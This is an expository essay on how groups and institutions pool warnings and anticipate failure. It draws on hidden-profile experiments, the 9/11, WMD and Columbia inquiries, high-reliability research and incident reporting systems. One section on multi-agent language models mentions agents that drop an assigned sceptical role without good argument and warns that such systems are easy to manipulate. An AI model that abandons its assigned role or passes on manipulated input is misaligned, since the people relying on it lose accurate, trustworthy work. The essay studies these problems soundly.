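The strongest members also benefited from intermittent contact. When contact was constant, weaker members tended to copy the strongest member, who then had nothing to learn from them. With breaks, the weaker members developed their own routes, which sometimes contained a section the strongest member could use.

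This result, from people who could decide for themselves when to copy, is close to what the simulations predict. But everyone could see how long a route was, so they knew which ones were worth copying, whereas scenario writers have no such measure. The participants also worked on identical problems with identical information, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one person has a fact that the others need.

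A lab should therefore probably not share everything on the same timetable. If writers exchange drafts every third week, someone who finishes the day after an exchange waits almost three weeks for a reaction. That delay may be good for the variety of ideas, but colleagues should hear about a near miss sooner. The lab could share facts at once and exchange interpretations at intervals, although neither experiment tested that combination.

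### Facts that only one person knows

People who share easily can agree too much, but members of face-to-face groups often fail to share facts even when nobody stops them. Psychologists study this failure with hidden profiles, problems in which the best choice becomes clear only when members combine facts they hold separately.

Suppose four reviewers at the imaginary lab have to choose between testing scenario A and scenario B. There are four reasons to test A and three to test B, all equally good. Each reviewer knows all three reasons for B but only one reason for A, and no two know the same reason for A. Each therefore arrives preferring B by three reasons to one. If they pooled everything they knew, they would choose A by four to three.

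Chance alone makes the reviewers unlikely to change their minds. If each reviewer mentions a given fact with a probability of 30 per cent, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. A reviewer would change her mind only if she heard all three of her colleagues' reasons for A, which would happen less than 3 per cent of the time. The meeting would end in agreement, and the reviewers might well feel they had discussed the matter thoroughly.

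Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students a similar problem, choosing among three candidates for student body president. When everyone had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was divided among the members in a way that hid that candidate's advantages, fewer than a quarter did.

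In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. They found that groups mentioned more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information. Meeting in person or communicating by computer made no difference, so a lab cannot solve the problem just by moving the discussion to a chat channel.

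They also compared two ways of measuring how well a group pools what it knows. The quality of decisions depended more on how many of the separately held facts were mentioned than on how much of the discussion was about them. This suggests asking each person in turn, before the group starts to debate, for anything that only she may know, as in a premortem. Such a round would not have helped the students if they had then ignored what they heard. In the experiments on dissent, groups used their facts better when members started with different preferences.

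The reviewers in this example all want the right answer. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) gave groups of three a hidden profile and led members of some groups to cooperate with each other and members of other groups to compete with each other. Competing members held back more of the information that only they had. They shared the information that everyone had about as much as cooperating members did, which makes the withholding look deliberate.

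Competing groups also made worse decisions. The statistical analysis traced this mainly to members' reluctance to give up their first preference when the evidence went against it, and less to withholding. In a second experiment, mistrust helped explain both the reluctance and the withholding. So if the lab makes its reviewers compete for a bonus, requiring them to publish all their notes would solve only part of the problem, because they might read each other's notes mainly to find reasons to dismiss them.

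These experiments on competition partly fill the gap that Shore and colleagues left by varying the network but not the rewards. But the groups were small and met only briefly. Colleagues who expect to work together for years have more reason to help each other, and more time to build up grudges.

### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can now run similar experiments on groups of language models. They can give copies of one model different files, control which messages each receives, and repeat the experiment thousands of times. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave hidden profiles to groups of agents based on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With every model, the groups were less accurate than a single agent that had all the facts.

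They also varied how cooperative the agents were. Cooperative agents tended to agree too readily, while agents that contradicted each other more had trouble reaching a decision. This resembles the conflict between agreement and accuracy in human groups. However, models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones may pool their facts better.

Similar results may have different causes in AI agents and in people. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that engineers can learn from research on human organisations but should not apply it unchanged. An agent's incentives come from a reward that its designers specify, so it has no bonus or promotion to protect. Agents also don't consistently keep to an assigned role over a long exchange. For example, an agent playing a sceptical reviewer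 may stop being sceptical after several messages without having been given a good argument.

Xian and colleagues describe two ways developers divide medical decisions among agents. Some systems give each agent a medical specialty and combine their opinions, sometimes after a debate, which leaves more room for different interpretations. Others give each agent one step in a fixed procedure, which makes coordination more predictable and makes it easier to trace errors.

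Separating AI agents may also preserve less variety than separating people does. Two copies of the same model have learned from the same data, so they may overlook the same danger even if they never exchange a message. A lab that uses AI agents to imagine failures might therefore get more from combining different models, or models and people, than from keeping copies of one model apart. The lab would also have to monitor what the agents pass on to each other. Xian and colleagues warn that multi-agent systems are easier to manipulate than a single model and sensitive to faulty components, and each additional link gives a faulty agent another way to pass on a mistake.

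## Official inquiries into 9/11, Iraqi weapons and the shuttle Columbia

The laboratory game about a terrorist plot contained all the clues that players needed. Officials cannot be sure that all the clues they need are available, and what they do with a clue can affect their careers. Three American inquiries looked at what can go wrong, and they recommended quite different remedies. One examined the attacks of 11 September 2001, when members of the Islamist group al Qaeda flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Another examined why intelligence agencies had wrongly agreed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and the third examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

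### An attack that officials had imagined

*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Several officials had thought of something close to the attack, although the phrase "failure of imagination" suggests that nobody had.

In 1998 Richard Clarke, who led counterterrorism work at the White House, chaired a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, what they could do. The Pentagon's officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

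In August 1999 the FAA's security intelligence office described several ways in which al Qaeda might hijack a plane, including a "suicide hijacking operation". Its analysts judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because they assumed that al Qaeda wanted to trade hostages for prisoners, and such an attack would leave no chance to negotiate. Specialists on al Qaeda could have tested that assumption, but the CIA wrote no assessments of possible hijackings.

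NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, also practised against aircraft used as weapons. Someone suggested an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract too much from their main subject, a war in Korea. Meanwhile a Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative, was studying the legal issues of shooting down such a plane.

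Between them, these people had thought of the suicidal hijackers, the target, the lack of authority to shoot and the legal questions. Nobody combined their work into a plan. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the hard part was developing and testing such scenarios, then acting on them. It called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". American analysts already had a routine for this, developed in the decades after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The Commission summarised it in four steps and compared them with what the agencies had done.

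| Step | What happened with aircraft as weapons |
|---|---|
| Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyse the idea from the enemy's side |
| Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous attacks | The centre drew up no list of signs, such as suspects learning to fly large jets |
| Collect intelligence on those signs | Nobody asked agencies to look for them |
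| Build defences, or at least arrange an earlier warning | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation experts analysed defences against a plane under terrorist control |

In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had aroused suspicion in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders heard about him in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the news had no effect on warnings. With an attack scenario and a list of warning signs, they might have seen why the arrest mattered. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the methods for preventing surprise "were not really tried".

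But the routine would have taken a lot of analysts' time. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, when there were tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats. The Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts, who mostly worked on intelligence collection. It set up a branch for longer-term assessment in July 2001 but struggled to find about ten analysts for it, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September. The Commission did not estimate how many scenarios a staff of that size could have taken through all four steps.

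### Facts that nobody put together

Other failures had more to do with coordination. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, picked up the first names of three men it suspected of planning something. Its own database would have shown that "Nawaf" was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi, but the agency saw its job as answering requests, so it waited to be asked. Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar attended a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, and the CIA then lost track of them in Bangkok. In March, officials in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this on to the FBI.

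Zegart (2011), in *Implementing Change*, shows that information was also not shared within a single agency, the FBI. Within seven weeks in the summer of 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that al Qaeda might be sending people to American flight schools, agents in Minneapolis detained Moussaoui, and the New York office began searching for Mihdhar and Hazmi, who would help hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The FBI had 56 largely independent field offices, and none of the agents on these cases knew about the other cases.

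No one was clearly in charge of the problem either. When the Commission asked who should have managed the Kuala Lumpur case, the head of the CIA's operations directorate said that everyone involved was responsible. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit said he did not think it was his job to direct others. In December 1998 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, had written in a memo, "We are at war", and demanded that the agencies spare no resources. The NSA's director thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

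Incentives also discouraged officials from sharing information. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, explains that they risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing the wrong information, gained little by sharing the right information and faced no punishment for withholding it. *Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) quotes an FBI supervisor's warning from the 1990s that sharing could be a "career stopper". Justice Department rules had also created a legal "wall" between intelligence officials and criminal investigators.

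In *Remaking Domestic Intelligence*, Posner quotes Senator Richard Shelby's explanation of the FBI's habits. The bureau trained agents to prosecute criminals and rewarded and promoted them for doing so, and its career paths favoured investigations after a crime over long-term analysis. Agents gathered information into "cases" that could prove a particular suspect guilty in court. This looks like a multitasking problem, because convictions are easy to count and prevented attacks are not. The system also discouraged the sharing and imagination that prevention needed. Agents had little reason to send a stray fact to another office, and their training taught them to distrust guesses from incomplete evidence, which imagining future attacks requires.

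The same agencies did work together for a few weeks in December 1999. The FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, shared information widely, and some intelligence reached local police and airport managers who had never seen it before. People were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Then Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives over the Canadian border. The Commission thought shared information about a real, named terrorist mattered at least as much as the general nervousness.

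This episode shows that a concrete case could overcome the agencies' unchanged structure, laws and career rules, at least for a while. But after the alert the government relaxed, and Tenet's attempts to raise a similar alarm in the summer of 2001 failed. An organisation that needs an arrest or a near miss before its units cooperate will have trouble with a danger that produces neither.

### Putting someone in charge

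The Commission thought "information sharing" was too narrow a name for the problem. In its chapter on reform, it distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines a problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define it together. It proposed a National Counterterrorism Center that would pool intelligence, plan operations, assign tasks to agencies and check that they carried them out. A new national intelligence director would control the national intelligence budget and put forward candidates to run the intelligence agencies.

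The proposals for sharing were less centralised. Under the old "need to know" rule, officials had to show that they needed information before seeing it, which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need it. The Commission wanted authors to separate what a report says from how the agency learned it, so that more people could read the report. Agencies would keep their own databases but let others search them, with a record of who had looked at what. The Commission also wanted the FBI to have a specialist national security workforce with its own recruitment, training and rewards.

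Together these proposals would change incentives, authority and access. The commissioners admitted that the new center might concentrate too much power. They also complained that the government already had at least four separate units analysing terrorism and had too few experts to staff them. Congress adopted the main recommendations, with changes, in December 2004.

### Agencies that agreed and were wrong

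Three months later, the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) described nearly the opposite failure. In October 2002, the intelligence agencies had jointly estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had larger biological weapons capabilities than before the 1991 Gulf War and had stockpiled between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that almost all of this was false.

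The mistake began after the Gulf War, when the agencies discovered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and their analysts sensibly resolved not to do so again. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors, as he would have if he were hiding weapons. The attacks of 2001 then reinforced the fear of underestimating an enemy. The WMD Commission found that the analysts' assumptions, though not foolish, had hardened from working hypotheses into "more or less unrebuttable conclusions". Analysts accepted weak evidence for these assumptions and explained away evidence against them.

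Analysts assessing Iraq's weapons also failed to imagine enough, but their failure led them to overestimate a threat. They could easily picture hidden weapons, but gave too little thought to the possibility that Saddam was behaving suspiciously without having any. A team that only imagines dangers would not have corrected this, because somebody also had to imagine harmless explanations for the alarming evidence.

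The agencies also failed to pass on what they knew. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003, CIA officials had new reasons to doubt an informant known as "Curveball", whose claims were central to the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. They did not tell policymakers about these doubts.

More central control could make a shared assumption harder to challenge. Agencies that settle on one opinion, like the imaginary lab's two reviewers, lose the chance that one of them will notice what the others missed. Disagreeing with someone may also become riskier when that person controls the budget.

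Having separate agencies did not prevent the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission described the 15 American intelligence agencies as a community "in name only", and many foreign services had also believed that Iraq had the weapons. These organisations had different bosses, but they knew the same history of Iraqi behaviour and had little good evidence against what it suggested.

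The WMD Commission therefore wanted stronger leadership to combine agencies' efforts to collect information, but it also wanted to keep a diversity of analysis, with structured debate between agencies. These two aims are in tension. The commission also urged policymakers to question important assessments sharply and to ask what else might be true. Its recommendations would separate the gathering of facts from their interpretation, as the network experiments suggested, but the same director would oversee both.

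### Engineers who could not get a picture

Columbia was 81.7 seconds into its launch on 16 January 2003 when a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA teaching case (2013), the piece was up to 27 inches long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Engineers confirmed the strike on film but could not tell from the footage how badly it had damaged the wing.

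They therefore asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Spaceflight Now published the investigators' account of what followed. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, took the request to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to get images from the military. Hale agreed to look into it. A manager at a contractor made a second request, and Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, made a third. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures, found none and stopped the effort to get them. Rocha wrote a protest but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

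The investigators counted three requests and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Before they published their report, their chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting another agency's offer to take pictures. Pictures would have answered the engineers' question, but according to the journalist Furniss, Gehman said it was unknown whether they would have changed the outcome.

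These engineers had imagined the failure and told others about it, but they lacked the authority to order the pictures. Managers wanted proof that the pictures were necessary, which the engineers could not get without the pictures. Something similar had happened before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Zegart recounts that engineers worried about cold weather because they had seen differences in the seals after earlier flights, but they did not have the quantitative analysis that NASA's procedures called for.

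The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them better. The Board considered management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every exception to them and determine which events counted as anomalies. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board wanted to remove one group of people from the control of managers who had a launch schedule to keep, unlike the 9/11 Commission, which wanted to bring separate units under common direction.

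Both proposals would give someone the power to act on a concern, so they are less contradictory than they look. At NASA, the people with that power also had a schedule to protect. An independent authority would remove this conflict of interest, but it would still depend on people inside the programme to report a foam strike. If it were too remote, its staff might hear of problems only after someone had judged them serious.

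### Posner's objections to centralisation

Richard Posner, the federal judge who wrote *Intelligence Failures* with Garicano, became a leading critic of the 9/11 Commission. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, he believed the Commission exaggerated the benefits of central control and neglected research on surprise attacks and on organisations.

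*U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy* (2008), a review of three of Posner's books, sets out his argument against merging intelligence agencies. Agencies often lack information, and what they have can be interpreted in many ways. Merging them solves neither problem and may produce one big consensus. People who go along with a mistaken consensus share the blame, while a dissenter who turns out to be wrong is blamed alone. Posner also compares a central intelligence office to central economic planning, in which the planner can never gather dispersed knowledge quickly enough. He therefore sees having several agencies study the same evidence as a safety measure, whereas the Commission saw it as duplication that the country could not afford.

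The reviewer agrees with much of this but points out that intelligence has no equivalent of the price system, which lets buyers and sellers act on each other's knowledge without a planner, so separate agencies still need a coordinator to make sure they exchange views. Zegart adds that competition works less well between agencies than between firms. Badly run agencies seldom close, as badly run firms may, so weak practices can survive beside better ones.

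Posner did want a new domestic intelligence agency, perhaps with as few as 1,500 employees, that would watch for threats and leave arrests to the FBI. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports separating work that is hard to measure, such as watching for threats, from work with countable results, such as arrests. The 9/11 Commission preferred to keep both tasks at the FBI because terrorism cases often grow out of ordinary crimes, such as smuggling, and quickly lead to arrests. It also feared that another agency would make it harder to share information. The choice depends on whether better incentives would outweigh the extra handovers, and neither side had figures for that.

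How an organisation groups its units can matter as much as how centralised it is. Zegart gives an example from Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, in which nine analysts each watch one type of terrorist group in one region. A bureau chief reports a concern to the director if at least two of the bureau's three analysts raise an alarm, and the director warns the president if at least two of the three bureaus report one.

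| | Region A | Region B | Region C | At least two alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al Qaeda | Alarm | Alarm | None | Yes |
| Groups linked to Iran | Alarm | None | Alarm | Yes |
| Other groups | Alarm | None | None | No |
| At least two alarms? | Yes | No | No | |

If each bureau covers a region, only Region A reports a concern and the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers a type of group, two bureaus report concerns and the director warns the president, even though the analysts, their evidence and the rules are the same. With a different pattern of alarms, only the regional structure would lead to a warning. Under either structure, a director who could see all nine entries would know that five analysts were worried.

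Bureaus can mislead a director even when they all report correctly. In another example, one bureau finds that 10 of 50 groups linked to al Qaeda are planning attacks, compared with none of 10 linked to Iran. A second bureau finds 10 of 10 for al Qaeda and 40 of 50 for Iran. Both report that the al Qaeda groups are more likely to attack. But the combined figures are 20 of 60 for al Qaeda and 40 of 60 for Iran, so the director would reach the opposite conclusion if she saw the numbers. This is an argument for bureaus to share their evidence as well as their conclusions, which they can do without merging.

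### Whether the cure matched the illness

In *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (2005), the political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long argued that the 9/11 Commission's remedies did not follow from its diagnosis. The Commission's own findings partly support this. The Counterterrorist Center already existed and could have used the four steps without a new director above it, and the three FBI offices that missed each other's clues already had a common boss. According to a participant's account in the CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform*, the basic issues in drafting the law were how much central authority was needed and where in the government to put it, neither of which concerns how to test a scenario or challenge an assumption.

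The Commission's partial answer was that the missed clues were symptoms and the underlying fault was that nobody was in charge. That explanation fits the Kuala Lumpur case better than the rejected NORAD exercise. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the largest reforms did not necessarily follow from the lessons of the attacks, but some were needed anyway, such as separating the job of leading all the agencies from that of running the CIA.

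Even a well-chosen reform may fail because officials resist it. Zegart argues that each agency has reasons to protect its own territory, although all of them would do better if they worked together. Leaders also leave before they can finish major changes. Between 2001 and the time she wrote, CIA directors served two years on average and the FBI's top counterterrorism officials about one, compared with seven for company chief executives. She concludes that reformers should rely less on forceful leaders and more on changing what each person gains by cooperating.

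Sales reached a similar conclusion about sharing. Congress removed much of the legal wall after the attacks, but agencies still wanted influence and independence. If the FBI gives the CIA a fact that leads to a breakthrough, the CIA may get the credit. Sales suggests compensating agencies when others use their information, or paying cash bounties to analysts who share. Posner doubted that sharing was still the problem because he thought officials had corrected most of the defects before the attacks, but the episodes from 2000 and 2001 make that hard to accept.

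Resistance to reform is not always a mistake, however. Insiders told the WMD Commission that the intelligence agencies had "an almost perfect record of resisting external recommendations". In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, Zegart, Rovner and Long (2006) debated Zegart's claim that the agencies' failure to prepare for terrorism after the Cold War was an "adaptation failure". Rejecting a proposal is evidence of such a failure only if the proposal would have helped. If Long and Rovner are right to doubt the Commission's remedies, some resistance might have been good judgement.

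Later experience does not settle the argument over centralisation, because the new director received only part of the power that reformers wanted. Rovner and Long (2015), in *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?*, wrote that reformers had sought a single office with real power over budgets, personnel and operations, and that in 2005 they "finally got their wish". However, the WMD Commission had said that this office had broad responsibilities but "only ambiguous authorities".

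### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The 9/11 Commission began its chapter on foresight by acknowledging the problem of hindsight. It cited the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's observation that signals are much easier to sort after the event. If one of 100,000 warnings is true and analysts discard 99.9 per cent of the false ones, they still have about 100 false warnings alongside the true one. The NORAD proposal stands out today because part of it came true, but nobody has counted the equally strange ideas that planners rejected and that never came true.

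Hindsight also affects claims about what would have worked. The Commission believed that an analysis from al Qaeda's point of view would "soon" have shown that the plotters needed a pilot willing to die. That may be true, but the commissioners already knew how the attacks had been carried out. They were more cautious about the value of putting Hazmi and Mihdhar on a watchlist, which they thought would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself, since al Qaeda found replacements when other operatives could not enter the country. Clarke conceded that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks either.

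Inquiries also have few uneventful cases to compare with the disasters. If investigators found an ignored warning before nine out of ten disasters, but would also find one in nine out of ten uneventful years, ignored warnings would not distinguish the two. According to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, Gehman said that a report on everything NASA did well would have been thicker than the one on the accident.

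The WMD Commission tried to reduce the problem of judging from one disaster by studying other cases. It credited the intelligence agencies with helping to persuade Libya to give up its weapons and with exposing the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It concluded that failures like those over Iraq were not universal but were still too common. Studying several cases gives a better basis for judgment, though outsiders can't check all of the commission's work because the public version of its report leaves out the chapter on Iran and North Korea.

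The members of an inquiry also have to agree with one another. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* accuses the 9/11 Commission's leaders of putting accuracy second to keeping good relations with victims' families and avoiding partisan splits. Posner also complained that the commission's search for consensus distorted the issues. Congress can act more easily on a unanimous report, but readers cannot see which conclusions some members of the inquiry doubted.

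Learning from one failure can also lead to the opposite failure. The analysts who overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002 were trying not to repeat their underestimate of 1991. An organisation may begin to believe too many warnings if it reads only about ignored ones, or stop heeding warnings if it reads only about false alarms.

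## Field studies of hazardous industries and their reporting systems

Official inquiries examine organisations that have just had a disaster. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant, because these ran hazardous operations with very few accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

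### Routines and worry on the flight deck

On an aircraft carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with people, fuel and weapons, so the crew rely on strict routines. Sailors wear jerseys coloured by job, and before flying begins, a line of them walks the deck to pick up anything an engine could suck in. Yet anyone on deck, however junior, can stop a landing. In a case that later writers often retell, a sailor on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. His superiors sent planes already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony.

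They rewarded him for interrupting everyone's work even though he had caused the problem himself. If the imaginary AI lab cut a tester's bonus for leaving a live key in a log file, she would have a strong reason to delete the key and say nothing.

On the aircraft carriers, orders followed rank in quiet periods, but during intense flying whoever knew most about a problem made the decision. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts wrote in 1993 that crews coordinated by being heedful, meaning that each person did his own job while picturing how it fitted with everyone else's. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five habits of high-reliability organisations: they worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from mistakes and defer to expertise over rank.

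On this evidence, tight routines can help people anticipate trouble. A crew who all know what a normal landing looks like will quickly notice an odd one. This works best for failures that begin with a visible departure from normal, and a new kind of failure may not begin that way.

The researchers chose these organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones with bad records, so some of the habits may be just as common in organisations that have accidents. Carrier crews also get constant practice with small mishaps, while a team guarding against something that has never happened gets none.

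### Perrow, Sagan and the limits of safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Roberto explains, Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see or predict. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow a fixed order with little slack, so trouble spreads quickly. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties.

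Perrow also thought that interactive complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of authority. People facing an unexpected interaction need the freedom to investigate and improvise, which favours local control, but a tightly coupled process needs an immediate, rehearsed response, which favours central control. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide them.

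The carriers are the best answer to this, since their crews switched between the two. But the crews could switch because they recognised what kind of situation they were in. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't recognise theirs, because their instruments misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling water.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in a record that looked like high reliability because no one had ever set off a nuclear war by accident. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, it was wired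 wrongly and signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The alarm was a safeguard, but it created a new danger. The psychologist James Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Sagan's cases suggest that adding a defence can create new weaknesses in the others.

Backups can also make people careless. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10 per cent of faults. If two equally careful inspectors worked independently, together they would miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxed because the other was there, and missed 35 per cent, together they would miss about 12 per cent, which is more than the one inspector missed alone.

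Sagan thought politics made learning harder still. The people who know most about a near miss are often those it would embarrass, so they have reason to hide it or to describe it as proof that the safeguards worked.

La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that good organisation prevents every accident. The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. A long safe record cannot refute a theory that predicts an accident eventually, and supporters of high-reliability research can explain any accident by saying that the organisation had lost the right habits.

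Critics also disagree about which systems Perrow's theory covers. Roberto reports that Marais, Dulac and Leveson argued in 2004 that designers deliberately made American air traffic control loosely coupled, so that trouble in one sector of airspace seldom affects another. If so, its good safety record does not count against Perrow, but it does support building in slack as a practical remedy. Scott Snook, who studied how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, argued that coupling changes over time, so a system can be loosely coupled on most days and become tightly coupled in rare situations. An AI lab may similarly have plenty of time to investigate an odd test result months before a release but none in the final week.

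### Three systems for passing on warnings

Reporting systems are meant to pass warnings to the people who need them. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the American aviation reporting system to TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

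Something very similar happened in the nuclear industry. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators wrongly cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The power companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share information about such incidents and inspect each other's plants.

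British health services borrowed the idea of incident reporting largely from aviation, hoping that when one hospital noticed a fault, all of them would correct it. Their largest system, the National Reporting and Learning System, covered England and Wales, but England has since replaced it.

| | Aviation: NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nuclear power: INPO | Health care: National Reporting and Learning System |
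|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, as volunteers | Companies that run nuclear plants | Mainly health service staff, through their own organisations |
| Protection | Anonymity and a waiver of most penalties for unintended violations | Confidentiality within the industry | Weaker, because many staff report to their own managers |
| Who analyses | Aviation experts working for NASA | INPO staff and experts on loan from plants | Local managers and national analysts |
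| How lessons return | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Recommendations that inspectors later check | Safety alerts and local feedback, often very little |
| Evidence of results | Many individual corrections | Better plant performance, with no comparison group | Mixed |

Much of the aviation system's design is a response to an early mistake. The FAA started the programme in 1975 and ran it itself, promising not to punish most people who reported. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that people in aviation still distrusted a scheme run by the agency that enforced the rules, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. The promise was not enough while the FAA both received the reports and had the power to punish the people who made them.

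The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) protects people who break a rule from fines and from losing their licence, even temporarily, if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. They must also have had no violation on record for five years and must report within ten days. The FAA can still find that they broke the rule, and it can act on evidence from elsewhere. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the names included. The protection therefore covers mainly events in which nobody was harmed, which an authority is least likely to hear about otherwise.

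According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They can telephone the reporter with questions, but afterwards NASA removes all identifying details and destroys the original. NASA's rules for the system bar analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. Destroying names makes the promise of confidentiality believable, but it also means that nobody can ask the reporter what else happened if a similar event a year later makes the report more important.

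By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA has no power to correct a problem itself. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that crews could mistake for part of a usable taxiway. In 2026 NASA said the system had also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical stages of flight. But it called the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

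The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can press its members to act on its recommendations. Its inspectors, some of them from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and check whether it has acted on earlier recommendations. INPO grades each plant and does not publish the grades, but it announces them to the chief executives as a group, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. The companies accept this partly because a serious accident at one plant could close every plant. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this shared risk.

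This pressure has sometimes worked only with outside help. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's managers were to blame, and senior executives left.

American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since INPO began, but federal rules became stricter over the same period, and every company joined, so there is no comparison group. Meltdowns are too rare to provide much evidence either way. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island had the country's only meltdown at a large commercial plant, and they have run for more than 4,000 since. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one in ten chance of happening that early.

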